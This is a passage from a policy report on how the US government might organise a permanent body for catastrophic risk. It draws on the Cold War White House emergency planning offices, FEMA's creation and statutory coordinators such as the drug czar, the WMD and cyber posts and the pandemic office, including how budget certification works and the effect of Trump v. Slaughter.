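| CSIS working group, in Friedrichs | Office inside the NSC | Biological threats | Integrate budgets, oversee strategy, coordinate response |
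| NCARS Act, from the U.S. Congress | One NSC official | Extreme weather and other natural hazards | Require agencies to join working groups, write a strategy, review spending |
| Phillips-Robins | Existing agencies, reporting to OMB | Threats that could kill tens of millions | Require annual risk plans and change cost-benefit analysis |

Of the six functions a permanent body could perform, warning is the one most of these proposals leave out. Only the National Warning Office would have warning as a main duty. The Council on Strategic Risks mentions early warning by diplomats and development workers, but makes no one responsible for taking bad news to the president. Both biodefense plans would strengthen intelligence on biological threats, but mostly through officials outside the new White House post.

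No proposal that covers several kinds of catastrophe includes influence over budgets. The two biodefense plans include strong budget influence, and the NCARS Act would allow a review of spending. None of the seven provides for budget certification. More proposals include planning and coordination, perhaps because a president can order both without taking control of money away from a department or a congressional committee.

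## The White House emergency planning offices of 1947 to 1973

Most of the proposals above would put a new office in the White House. The United States had an emergency planning office there from 1949 to 1973. It mainly prepared the economy and the civilian government for a major war, including a nuclear attack on American cities. President Nixon then abolished it and divided its work among several departments. In 1979 President Carter combined most of that work in FEMA.

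The office and its predecessors did two kinds of work. Mobilization meant turning workers, factories and raw materials to the needs of war. Civil defense meant protecting civilians from attack with shelters, warnings and evacuation. Presidents repeatedly joined these two jobs and separated them again, as the dates in the National Archives' *Records of the Federal Emergency Management Agency* show:

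| Body | Years | Location | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Resources Board | 1947–53 | Independent, then the Executive Office from 1949 | Advice on future mobilization |
| Office of Defense Mobilization | 1950–58 | Executive Office | War production, later also long-range planning, stockpiles and disaster relief |
| Federal Civil Defense Administration | 1950–58 | Executive Office for a few weeks, then independent | Civil defense |
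| Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization | 1958–61 | Executive Office | All of the above |
| Office of Emergency Planning (Office of Emergency Preparedness from 1968) | 1961–73 | Executive Office | Mobilization planning, stockpiles and disaster relief, with only an advisory role in civil defense |

### From the resources board to the 1958 merger

The National Security Act of 1947 created the National Security Resources Board and the National Security Council, and made the board's chairman a member of the council. The board advised the president on how the country should use its industry, labor and raw materials in a future war. It also considered whether essential industries should move to safer places.

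The Korean War soon reduced the board's role. In December 1950 President Truman set up the Office of Defense Mobilization to direct current war production, which left the board with long-range studies. President Eisenhower objected to this division. The American Presidency Project's *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 3 of 1953* (1953) states that the war effort had shown it was "artificial" to separate planning for the future from the programs of the present. In June 1953 he merged the two bodies under the name Office of Defense Mobilization, using a reorganization plan, a procedure that let a president rearrange agencies unless Congress objected. An office that only studies distant dangers could easily lose its role as the board did, because the president relied on a different office once a real emergency began.

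Eisenhower also gave the merged office control over the national stockpile of strategic materials. Until then, the secretaries of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Interior had decided what to store. Now the director of the mobilization office made the final decision, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, bought the materials.

Truman moved civil defense planning from the Pentagon to the resources board in 1949, and the board's proposals became the basis of a law that made the Federal Civil Defense Administration an independent agency in January 1951. The agency had little success getting other departments to help, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961). In 1952 Truman ordered every department to plan how it would support civil defense and keep its own essential work going after an attack. The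 committee found that the departments "took the assigned responsibilities lightly" and never produced full plans.

The problems continued when the two agencies began assigning tasks themselves. Between 1954 and 1956 the civil defense agency gave 33 broad areas of responsibility to six departments and one other agency, and the mobilization office issued 11 orders of its own. The House committee considered the assignments vague, poorly supervised and sometimes in conflict, and neither agency had a master plan for measuring progress. The mobilization office expected departments to pay for the extra work from their own budgets, while the civil defense agency offered a little money.

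Eisenhower responded in April 1958 by proposing another merger, which would combine the two agencies in the Executive Office. In his *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan of 1958* (1958), he argued that their functions "transcend the responsibility of any single department or agency" and that only the president should hold them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made almost the same argument in 2024 for putting biodefense in the White House. In June 1958 a Senate subcommittee considered a measure to block the merger (Senate Committee on Government Operations, *Disapproving Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1958*, 1958), but the merger took effect on July 1.

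The 1958 plan moved the legal powers of both agencies to the president, who then delegated them to the new office's director. This raised the status of the work, but a president acting alone could revoke most of the director's powers.

### The 1961 split

The merged office became too large for the Executive Office, which exists to advise the president. It had about 1,700 employees, with a headquarters in Washington, an operating base in Battle Creek, Michigan, and eight regional offices. The House Committee on Government Operations called this an anomaly in the Executive Office. The office's higher position had not brought it much respect, and the committee described the staff as frustrated and timid after years of indifferent leadership.

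The office still struggled to assign emergency duties to departments. Its staff drafted nine executive orders to do this, but the orders never reached the president for signature. In January 1961, days before the Eisenhower administration ended, the director began issuing orders on his own authority instead. He had completed 14 of a planned 32 when President Kennedy took office. McKinsey, a consulting firm that studied the office for the government, blamed part of the delay on the office's growth, which it said had given staff an interest in keeping work for themselves.

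Frank Ellis, Kennedy's new director, agreed that the office should give up most of its operating work and concentrate on coordination, but he wanted to keep the fallout shelter program for the time being because he regarded shelters as the core of civil defense. Kennedy overruled him. In a speech to Congress on May 25, 1961, Kennedy described civil defense as insurance against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accidental war, any of which could happen even if American nuclear forces deterred a rational enemy. He assigned the shelter program to the Secretary of Defense, who was already responsible for defending the continent.

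Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, wanted a broad assignment so that responsibility would clearly be his. Kennedy's order of July 20 gave him nearly all of civil defense, including attack warning, emergency communications and grants to the states. About 1,000 employees moved to the Pentagon. The House committee expected the change to bring prestige and money, and Congress did provide four times as much for civil defense as in fiscal year 1960. The move was not the only reason for the increase, because Kennedy had also appealed to the public in person during a crisis over Berlin.

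The committee also repeated a warning that civil defense could get "lost" inside such a large department. Pentagon lawyers had advised in June 1961 that giving civil defense to one of the military services would downgrade it. Civil defense had its own assistant secretary of defense at first, but in 1964 the Pentagon moved it to the Army, where it stayed until 1972. The department's resources had helped civil defense only while the department's leaders cared about it.

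### How the office worked after 1961

What remained in the White House was a much smaller body, which Congress renamed the Office of Emergency Planning in September 1961. Congress limited its Washington staff to 310, and the administration planned for about 100 more people in the field. The White House's *Executive Order 11051*, which Kennedy signed in 1962, set out its duties at length. The director would:

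- decide which strategic materials the country should stockpile, and release them after an attack;
- design systems for sharing out scarce resources in a war, including rationing for consumers;
- plan how the federal government would survive an attack, with lines of succession, safe records and alternate sites;
- draft emergency laws and orders in advance;
- manage federal disaster relief;
- plan the country's recovery after an attack.

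The order also covered subjects that no department was responsible for, such as wartime censorship and economic warfare, and it made the director the president's representative to state governors on preparedness. The office had to be able to predict what resources would remain after an attack and identify shortages.

The director had real authority over stockpiles and could give instructions to GSA. In other areas, his role was usually to "advise and assist" the president. He could demand statistics and progress reports from agencies, and he was by law a member of the NSC, along with the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state and defense. But the order gave him no say over other agencies' budget requests, so if he learned that a department was neglecting its preparations, he could do little about it.

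Ellis told the House committee that Kennedy's 1961 order entitled him to set civil defense policy and assign duties, even to the Pentagon. David Bell, the president's budget director, replied that only the president could do that and that the office's influence would depend on the quality of its work. The committee sided with Bell. It also noted that planning offices of this kind tended to create paperwork and have only "nuisance" value to the agencies that ran programs and spent the money.

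War would have changed the director's position, because under the 1962 order he was to make the central decisions about how to use national resources in the first period of an emergency. No president ever had to use that arrangement, so it is hard to know whether departments that had paid little attention to the office in peacetime would have obeyed it after an attack.

### Oil, imports and the wage-price freeze

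Presidents also gave the office work that had little to do with nuclear war. The director investigated whether imports threatened national security, and by the early 1970s he chaired the government's Oil Policy Committee. The office was also responsible for telecommunications until Nixon (1970) proposed moving that work to a separate White House office.

The emergency office received its most unusual assignment on August 15, 1971, when Nixon froze wages, prices and rents for 90 days to slow inflation. A new Cost of Living Council made policy, and the office ran the freeze from day to day. Financial History (2021) explains that Nixon deliberately chose a small organization. He had worked as a lawyer in the Office of Price Administration in 1942 and had come to dislike its bureaucracy. At its wartime peak, that agency had 63,000 paid employees and more than 200,000 volunteers, according to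 Time's *Nixon's Grand Design for Recovery*.

According to a later essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review, the freeze was a success but the following decade of economic controls was a failure. The office had just over 300 employees and quadrupled its staff by borrowing people from other agencies and hiring temporary workers. It granted only six individual exceptions in 90 days, and annual inflation fell by just over two percentage points. In November two new agencies took over the controls, and the office returned to its usual work.

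The assignment partly fit the office's mandate, because the director was already required under the 1962 order to plan for stabilizing the economy in an emergency. It showed that a small permanent staff could expand quickly and run a national program at short notice, which would be valuable in a catastrophe. But moderate inflation was not the kind of emergency the office existed to prepare for. The office continued its disaster work during the freeze, though with so few permanent employees it probably had less time for long-range planning. Presidents would also be tempted to give a catastrophic risk office whatever problem was pressing at the time, because it would be a capable White House staff with no urgent crisis of its own.

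### Nixon's reorganization plan

On January 26, 1973, Nixon sent Congress a plan to abolish the emergency office, the White House science office and the National Aeronautics and Space Council. The text and his message appear in the United States Code's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973). (The National Archives' histories call it Plan No. 2, which is a mistake.)

Nixon gave two main reasons. He wanted a smaller Executive Office that set policy, checked results and left the departments to run programs. He also argued that the emergency office had coordinated preparedness so well that the departments could now take "full responsibility" for it. George Lincoln, the general who had led the office for four years, had retired earlier that month.

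The argument about program management was partly persuasive, since disaster relief needs people in the field and the House committee had raised a similar objection in 1961. The argument from success was weaker, since departments may have cooperated because an office beside the president supervised them, and they might stop once it closed. Nixon still kept a coordinating role in the White House for fast-moving emergencies and gave it to the assistant in charge of executive management, who had many other duties. The financial argument was also weak, because Nixon estimated that closing the science office and the space council would save more than $2 million a year but gave no figure for the emergency office.

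A House subcommittee examined the plan on February 26, as the House Committee on Government Operations' *Reorganization plan no. 1 of 1973* (1973) records. Congress did not stop it, and it took effect on July 1. The plan moved the office's legal powers to the president, who then distributed them. The table also includes civil defense, which was already at the Pentagon, and the science office:

| Function | Destination in 1973 | Later home |
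|---|---|---|
| Disaster preparedness and relief | Department of Housing and Urban Development | FEMA |
| Continuity of government, mobilization and stockpile policy | GSA, with policy guidance from the NSC | FEMA |
| Investigations of imports | Treasury Department | Not included in FEMA |
| The director's seat on the NSC | Abolished | Not restored |
| Civil defense | Remained at the Defense Department | FEMA |
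| Science advice and coordination | National Science Foundation | OSTP |

GSA was a surprising choice for continuity of government. It had managed the stockpiles for years and knew the government's buildings, but it had no standing to tell the Defense or State departments how to prepare for a nuclear attack. The NSC was supposed to provide policy guidance, but the plan had removed the one council member whose main job was emergency preparedness.

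### Why the science office came back

The science office closed on the same day but reopened within three years. Kennedy had created the Office of Science and Technology in 1962 with powers taken from the National Science Foundation, which funds research. Nixon returned those powers to the foundation and asked its director, Guyford Stever, to serve as science adviser as well. Nixon planned to rely mainly on the Pentagon for advice on military technology.

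In May 1976 Congress passed a law that created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in the Executive Office and repealed the section of the 1973 reorganization plan that had moved the science functions to the National Science Foundation. Congress left the rest of the plan in force, so the Office of Emergency Preparedness stayed closed.

Nixon's division of the work probably explains part of the difference. Science policy had stayed under one official who already advised the White House, so Congress could restore the office without taking programs from several departments. Emergency work was now split among organizations in different departments, each with its own staff and congressional committees. Science advice also required few employees, while disaster relief and civil defense had large field operations that nobody wanted back in the Executive Office.

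The gap in emergency coordination remained. By 1978 OSTP, a science office, oversaw the federal earthquake program, coordinated dam safety, and was responsible for the emergency broadcast system.

### The creation of FEMA

On June 19, 1978, Carter proposed merging five agencies into a Federal Emergency Management Agency. Carter (1978), in *Federal Emergency Management Agency Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan*, wrote that the existing arrangement had "severely hampered" federal support for state and local emergency organizations. Three of the five agencies did work that had once belonged to the White House office: the Pentagon's civil defense agency, the housing department's disaster agency and GSA's preparedness agency. The other two dealt with fire prevention and federal insurance, including flood insurance.

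Carter's complaint contradicts Nixon's claim that the departments were ready to manage on their own. But both men were promoting their own plans, and Carter offered no study or example in his message. The 1973 plan was only partly to blame, because civil defense had been at the Pentagon since 1961, the housing department had run flood insurance since 1968, and the fire agency was created in 1974.

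The new agency was based on four principles. First, one official answerable to the president should supervise preparation for major emergencies. Second, civil defense systems should serve in natural disasters and accidents as well as nuclear attacks, since all of them require communications, warning and evacuation. Third, departments should handle emergencies by extending their normal work. Fourth, the agency should both respond to disasters and try to reduce the damage from future ones, for example through building standards in flood zones. Many states had already organized their emergency work to cover all hazards.

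FEMA's duties made it impractical to return the work to the Executive Office, although Carter did not explicitly argue against doing so. The new agency would sell flood insurance, train firefighters and operate through ten regional directors, the kind of program management Nixon had wanted out of the White House. Carter made FEMA an independent agency whose director reported to him. The director would also chair a committee with three of the president's senior assistants and the head of OMB, while the NSC and the Secretary of Defense would oversee civil defense policy. Carter expected to save $10 million to $15 million a year and eliminate about 300 jobs through attrition. *Executive Order 12127* (Carter, 1979) put the plan into effect, and the agency came into existence on April 1, 1979. It remained independent until 2003, when it became part of DHS.

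One of Carter's principles is poorly suited to catastrophic risk. He saw "no need to develop a separate set of Federal skills and capabilities" for rare catastrophes, because agencies could redirect resources from everyday use. This makes sense for a regional disaster such as a hurricane, but not under the conditions the 2022 Act requires planners to assume, in which infrastructure is down and the armed forces can offer little help.

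### How far the precedent applies

The old White House office is a good precedent for planning how to survive a catastrophe. It worked on food and other essential supplies, damaged industry, emergency government and long-term recovery, all of which would matter after an extreme pandemic or an asteroid impact as well as a nuclear war. Its work on continuity of government is especially relevant because Congress dropped a review of that subject from the 2022 bill.

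The office is a much weaker precedent for assessing and preventing catastrophes. It planned mainly for war with a nuclear-armed enemy and took the possibility of that war as given. Its duties under the 1962 order did not include estimating how likely a nuclear war was or comparing that danger with a pandemic. Diplomats and the armed forces were responsible for preventing the war. Kennedy held that civil defense could not deter an attack, while the House committee thought it strengthened deterrence by making the country harder to threaten. Even if the committee was right, the office would have helped prevent war only as a side effect of preparing for it.

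The office also had the advantage of planning for a well-known danger. Voters and politicians in the 1950s knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and the government spent huge sums on the military response. Kennedy still found that "apathy, indifference, and skepticism" surrounded civil defense. A modern successor responsible for less familiar dangers would probably find it even harder to hold a president's attention.

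None of the reorganizations solved the problem with the office's design. When the office ran large programs, it had staff and money but did not belong in the Executive Office. When it was small enough to belong there, it depended on the president's interest and had little influence over departments. Control of agencies' budget requests might have given a small office more influence, but no president gave it that power. The director had a seat on the NSC by act of Congress, but Nixon's plan, which Congress allowed to take effect, abolished both the office and the seat.

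## White House coordinators and what a statute secures

In 1988 Congress created the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy, whose director is often called the drug czar, and gave it some control over agencies' budget requests, which the Cold War emergency planners never had. Most proposals for a catastrophic risk body follow a similar model, with a small staff close to the president, a senior official with no other job, a strategy for the whole government and some say in agencies' budget requests.

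Congress has written four more posts of this kind into law, for nonproliferation, weapons of mass destruction (WMD), cybersecurity and pandemics. Other coordinators have existed only because a president wanted them. Presidents have left several of the five statutory posts empty, one apparently for good, although supporters of putting a post into law hope this will make it permanent.

### The drug office

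GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011) put federal drug control spending at about $22 billion in fiscal year 2010, spread over 49 departments, agencies and programs. The drug office's director oversees this work by writing a national strategy, assembling a combined drug budget and checking whether agencies are doing their part.

The legal powers are unusually strong for a coordinator. Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors*, the director has the rank of a cabinet secretary, needs Senate confirmation and may hold no other federal job. The director can require one agency to lend drug control staff to another, up to 50 people a year from the Defense Department and 10 from any other agency. The main intelligence and military intelligence programs are exempt unless the president or their own leaders agree to include them.

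Congress has also given the office more than $400 million a year in recent years, nearly all of it for grants. The largest program supports joint federal, state and local police work in areas with heavy drug trafficking, and another funds community groups that try to prevent drug use among young people.

The office has stayed open on annual funding when its legal authorization lapsed. GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) notes that the provisions authorizing it expired on September 30, 1997, but Congress funded it for the next year and renewed its authority in 1998. The authorization expired again after fiscal year 2010, and a 2018 law on opioids restored it.

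Its leadership has been less steady. The office had no Senate-confirmed director for about two years from January 2017, for most of 2021, and for a year from January 2025. Acting directors served during these gaps. The Senate confirmed James Carroll in January 2019, between the first two gaps, but *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role* (Sacco and Finklea, 2021) treats them as one. The most recent gap ended when the Senate confirmed Sara Carter by 52 votes to 48 (White House, *Sara Carter Confirmed As Drug Czar*, 2026).

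Sacco and Finklea also found that the office issued no strategy in 2017 or 2018, although the law then required one every year. The Partnership to End Addiction reported in 2025, in *Trump's new ONDCP, SAMHSA, and CDC nominees*, that the office's staff had "diminished significantly" since President Trump returned to office. The drug office has therefore survived, but for long periods it did only part of its job.

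### How budget certification works

Budget certification takes up several months of the normal budget cycle. Under the current statute, the steps are:

1. By July 1, the director sends each agency budget recommendations for the coming budget year and the four years after it.
2. The agency sends the director its draft drug budget when it sends the draft to its own superiors, before OMB sees it. If a program serves other purposes too, the agency must estimate the share that counts as drug control and show its method.
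3. The director reviews the draft. If it is too low to carry out the strategy, the director tells the agency in writing what funding and initiatives would make it adequate.
4. The agency must put those amounts in its submission to OMB. It adds an impact statement explaining what it changed and how the change affects its other work, and Congress later receives a copy.
5. The director checks the submission and either certifies or "decertifies" it. The decision goes to the relevant committees of Congress, along with the director's earlier objections and July recommendations.

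OMB and the president then decide what to ask Congress for, and certification does not bind them. Certification also does not bind Congress, which can provide more or less than the president requests.

The director also has powers over money Congress has already provided. An agency that wants to move more than $5 million, or 10 percent of a program, to another use needs the director's approval before it asks Congress. The request goes ahead if the director does not answer within 30 days, and the agency can appeal a refusal to the president. The director can also issue a "fund control notice" to direct when an agency spends its drug money or which activities it spends the money on. The notice cannot override a specific appropriation. An official who violates it can be suspended or dismissed. If the affected agencies agree, the director can transfer up to 3 percent of one agency's drug control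 funds to another.

Suppose Congress gave a catastrophic risk coordinator the same powers, and the national strategy called for a reserve of protective equipment to keep power stations and water plants running in a severe pandemic. In June the coordinator recommends $100 million for the reserve (all figures here are invented), but the health agency responsible for it drafts a request for $60 million. The coordinator objects in writing that the agency needs $40 million more, mostly for storage and replacing expired masks.

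The agency now has to ask OMB for $100 million. Its department has given it a fixed total, so the agency takes the extra $40 million from hospital grants and describes the cut in its impact statement. The coordinator certifies the submission. In November OMB, which wants to hold down spending, offers $70 million. The coordinator appeals, and the president settles on $85 million. The reserve gets $25 million more than the agency first wanted, and Congress can see that the president asked for $15 million less than the coordinator considered adequate.

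If the agency ignored the objection and asked OMB for $60 million, the coordinator could decertify the request and inform Congress. OMB could still side with the agency. The coordinator's influence would then depend on whether the president cared about the subject or a congressional committee was willing to add the money.

### Whether the power changed spending

GAO examined the drug office's certification process for the fiscal year 1999 budget. The office reviewed 14 departments and agencies, covering about 93 percent of the proposed drug budget, and certified all but the Defense Department. GAO then studied four agencies in detail and found that the process had not increased the proposed budgets of three of them.

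The clearest test was a budget dispute with the Pentagon. In September 1997 the Pentagon submitted a preliminary drug budget of $809 million. The drug office's director wanted $950 million, with the additional $141 million going to expand National Guard work and efforts in the Andes, Mexico and the Caribbean. The Secretary of Defense called the increase excessive and added that some of the Andean work needed new legal authority. The director decertified the budget in November and appealed to OMB and the president. The president eventually requested $883 million, which was $74 million more than the Pentagon had proposed and just over half of the increase the director wanted.

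The law at the time already required agencies to comply with the director's recommendations before submitting their budgets to OMB. The Pentagon did not comply, and GAO describes no penalty. The director obtained the money by appealing to more powerful people.

Certification had a less obvious effect at the agency that funds treatment for addiction. In October 1997 the drug office drafted a letter refusing to certify the agency's budget and asking for at least $450 million more for treatment and prevention. The health department agreed to add about $192 million, and its officials told GAO that changing a submission already at OMB was unusual. But OMB then cut other parts of the agency's budget. The president requested about $1.36 billion for the agency, slightly less than the roughly $1.4 billion the department had first sought that fall but about $40 million more than the previous year's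 budget.

The other two agencies lowered their requests and received certification anyway. The Drug Enforcement Administration's fall request was $82 million below its summer draft, and the Customs Service's was $71 million lower. The drug office accepted both because it considered their main programs adequately funded. Staff asked whether a budget matched the strategy, whether it included the initiatives the office had requested, and whether the amounts fit recent trends and were large enough to run the programs. Internal memos described the result as a collective opinion with no technical formula behind it. This judgment would be harder for catastrophic risk, because past spending is a poor guide to how much a country needs for a type of disaster it has never experienced.

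When GAO returned to the subject in 2011, the drug office said that the Pentagon's 1999 budget was the only one it had decertified. Its officials argued that the threat of decertification gave them leverage in negotiations. That is plausible, because the treatment agency gave way when threatened. But a director who rarely uses the power may also be avoiding fights with cabinet secretaries. GAO did not compare the agencies subject to certification with similar ones that were not, so its audits cannot show how much certification changed spending.

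Agencies told GAO in 2011 that the drug office's guidance sometimes arrived after they had finished their own budget drafts. In three of the previous five years, two of the six agencies GAO contacted had to send their drafts to their departments before the guidance came out. Officials at three agencies complained that the office set new priorities without suggesting what to cut to pay for them. Still, five of the six agencies rated the process somewhat or very effective at identifying priorities. In a 1993 review of the office, GAO had concluded that certifying every program, agency and department separately was impractical with the staff available.

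These findings suggest that certification would give a catastrophic risk coordinator moderate influence. The coordinator would force a discussion about neglected programs and show Congress where the gaps were, but would not win large funding increases that OMB opposed. The coordinator would also need enough budget analysts to read agencies' requests in time to affect them.

### Two coordinators for weapons of mass destruction

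Congress has twice ordered presidents to put someone in charge of preventing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Under the first law, from 1996, which appears in the U.S. Code as *National coordinator on nonproliferation*, the president "shall designate" a National Coordinator for Nonproliferation Matters in the Executive Office of the President. The coordinator advises the president, chairs the National Security Council's nonproliferation committee and coordinates federal research. The law made $2 million available to the Defense Department for research, but it did not give the coordinator an office or staff, or require Senate confirmation.

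It is unclear whether any president formally designated a coordinator. A president could have met the requirement by giving the title to someone already on the NSC staff, which would have changed little. In 1999 a commission that Congress set up to study the same problem recommended a new senior White House director for combating proliferation, so its members evidently did not think the 1996 law had solved the problem.

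The second law was much more ambitious. In August 2007 Congress created an office in the Executive Office of the President, led by a coordinator for preventing WMD proliferation and terrorism. The coordinator would be the president's principal adviser on the subject and write a strategy with measurable targets for each agency, according to the U.S. Code. PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 50, §2931*, adds that the coordinator would build and oversee budgets and report to Congress every year. The coordinator and the deputy needed Senate confirmation, and neither could hold another federal job.

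President George W. Bush signed the law but did not fill the post. *Time to Name a Coordinator for WMD Proliferation* (Reif 2008) cited a newspaper report that the White House had no plans to fill it soon because it considered existing coordination sufficient. The administration also doubted that Congress could constitutionally require a Senate-confirmed position inside the NSC, where such a coordinator would naturally work.

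A bipartisan commission that Congress created to study WMD terrorism looked into this dispute. In *Government Organization and Culture*, a chapter of its 2008 report, the commission noted that the post had been vacant for nearly 15 months and disagreed with the White House about whether it was needed. The deputy national security adviser for counterterrorism told the commission that he spent only about 15 percent of his time exclusively on WMD terrorism. Agencies described nearly 200 committees and working groups on WMD and terrorism, and one official complained that some issues had no manager while others had too many.

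Yet the commission advised Congress to drop the office from the law and require only a senior presidential adviser. NSC staff normally do not testify before Congress, but Senate-confirmed officials can expect to. The commission therefore feared that a confirmed coordinator would have to work outside the NSC and might give agencies instructions that conflicted with the NSC's. It wanted an adviser whom every department would see as speaking for the president, with authority to call meetings, assign tasks, settle disputes and correct budget shortfalls through OMB.

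Congress left the requirement in place, but the post was still empty when Bush's term ended, almost 18 months after he signed the law. President Obama then chose Gary Samore as White House Coordinator for Arms Control and WMD Terrorism, a post that the Arms Control Association (2009) nicknamed the WMD "czar." Samore worked on the NSC staff and did not go through Senate confirmation, so his appointment was closer to the commission's advice than to the law. Collina reported in *White House Fills Expanded WMD Post* that the job grew to include defense policy when Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall took over in 2013. The 2007 law, which is still in the U.S. Code, required an official who worked only on preventing WMD proliferation and terrorism. Apparently nobody has ever held the post in the form Congress specified.

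### The National Cyber Director

The cyber post began in 2009, when President Obama chose to add a cybersecurity coordinator to the NSC staff. John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, abolished the job in May 2018. Later that year Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to rethink the country's cyber defenses. Senator Angus King, a Maine independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, led it.

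In March 2020 the commission recommended a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director. Four of its members served in Congress and could introduce its recommendations as bills. One of them, Representative Jim Langevin of Rhode Island, introduced a bill to create the post that June, and Congress added the post to that year's defense authorization bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill over other matters, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

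Congress passed the bill creating the post just before news broke of the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian hackers entered several federal agencies' networks through a software update. The breach therefore did not prompt the bill, although years of smaller attacks had already made cybersecurity a familiar concern.

The director advises the president on cybersecurity, leads work on the national cyber strategy and reports to Congress every year. The director has less power over budgets than the drug office does. The director reviews agencies' budget proposals and tells their leaders whether they fit the strategy, but cannot certify or reject them. The office partly made up for this by issuing joint instructions with OMB each year from 2022 to 2024 on which cyber priorities agencies should fund.

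President Biden was slow to fill the post. He first appointed a deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity, and the Senate did not confirm Chris Inglis as the first director until June 2021. Congress funded a proper staff only that November, with $21 million in an infrastructure law. The new office's duties overlapped with those of the NSC's cyber team, the kind of conflict the WMD commission had warned about. After Inglis left in February 2023, an acting director ran the office for most of the ten months before the Senate confirmed Harry Coker. The Senate confirmed Trump's nominee, Sean Cairncross, in August 2025.

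The laws creating the cyber director and the WMD coordinator both provided for an office in the Executive Office of the President, a Senate-confirmed leader and a duty to write strategy. Bush objected to the coordinator position and never filled it, while Biden accepted the director position and Congress then funded a staff. A president's attitude when the law takes effect may therefore matter more than the law's exact wording.

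### Pandemics: a presidential team and a statutory office

Both types of coordinator have existed for pandemics. The Obama administration found it hard to coordinate health agencies, diplomats and the military during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and in 2016 it set up an NSC directorate for global health security and biodefense. No law required the directorate to exist. Bolton disbanded it in May 2018, the same month he abolished the cyber coordinator, and moved some of its staff to a team that also covered weapons proliferation. Tim Morrison, who led the combined team, later argued that the biodefense work had continued. But that work no longer had its own senior official when COVID-19 appeared, less than two years after the directorate closed. Biden restored the directorate in January 2021.

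Congress tried to secure this kind of work in December 2022 by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The president appoints its director without a Senate vote. Biden chose Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who later signed the CSIS working group's biodefense report. Friedrichs started in August 2023 and also led the NSC directorate, according to the homeland security news site HSToday. Having one leader for both reduced the risk of conflicting instructions, but it left the office closely tied to a team that the next president could dissolve.

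Goodman reported in *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, a 2025 CNN story, that the pandemic office held regular meetings under Biden where agencies shared their bird flu plans. Goodman put the office's staff at about 20, slightly more than NOTUS did. The meetings stopped when Trump took office in January 2025. By the end of June the office had no staff left, and Think Global Health, a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the administration had made no move to appoint a director.

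Several news outlets, including NOTUS, reported that Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, had led the office in early 2025. Think Global Health calls this a mistake. Parker was the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, leading a small presidential team that shrank until he resigned in July 2025. On that account, the statutory office had no director for more than 17 months.

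NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the White House brought in two officials during the 2026 Ebola outbreak. Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, came on loan from the health department in July to lead the pandemic office, and Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. The White House said the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were sharing the work. *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker from the health policy research group KFF, lists Brenner as the office's director but the post of global health security coordinator as vacant.

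Brenner and Idowu are the only biodefense officials the White House is publicly known to have added in 2026, though other NSC staff may work on biodefense part of the time. It is even harder to say who still works on resilience to other kinds of disaster, because the White House does not publish a list of NSC staff.

The shortage of people seems to have delayed at least one policy. In 2025 Trump ordered a pause on research that could make viruses more dangerous and gave OSTP deadlines of up to 180 days to write new rules. More than a year later, OSTP had not issued them. A former official blamed turnover, telling NOTUS that the people responsible at the NSC and OSTP "keep turning over." That explanation comes from one anonymous critic and may leave out disagreements about the policy itself.

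### What Congress can do about an empty post

Congress cannot fill any of these posts itself, because the Constitution has the president nominate senior officials and bars Congress from appointing executive officers. Courts are also reluctant to hear lawsuits from members of Congress claiming that a president has ignored a law, so Congress is left with political pressure. Committees can hold hearings, senators can delay votes on other nominees, and GAO can report that an office has missed its legal duties, as it did in a 2019 report on the drug office's strategies.

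Congress has a stronger tool in its control of money. It sometimes withholds part of a department's budget until an overdue report arrives, and it could withhold money from other White House offices until the president filled the post. But the president could veto the bill, and members would have to care enough about the post to accept a wider budget fight. Congress does not appear to have done this for the WMD coordinator.

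A better-drafted law could reduce the harm from a vacancy. Under the 2007 law, a deputy was to lead the WMD office whenever the coordinator's post was empty, but the deputy also needed a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation, so both posts stayed empty. Congress could instead name a career official to take over automatically, or require an existing official, such as the OSTP director, to submit the overdue reports until someone filled the post. A president could still ignore the coordinator's advice, but Congress would receive the assessments.

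### Removal after Trump v. Slaughter

A filled post can also lose its independence if the president can dismiss its holder for delivering unwelcome warnings. Congress traditionally protected some officials by giving them fixed terms and letting the president remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

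On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned Trump's firing of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission. According to *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the Court held that Congress may not protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from removal by the president.

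The ruling hardly affects the existing coordinators. The drug statute already states that the director serves "at the pleasure of the President," and the cyber director has no protection from removal either. But the ruling does bar an executive agency with real powers whose director or board the president could not easily fire, a design that might have appealed to people who want independent warnings about catastrophe. A body that certified budgets, moved staff between agencies or controlled spending would almost certainly be exercising executive power.

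An office that only estimated risks and published its findings might argue that it exercised no such power. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices fall outside the rule, but his examples were federal courts and the Federal Reserve. A risk office in the executive branch has little in common with either, so Congress could not rely on that argument.

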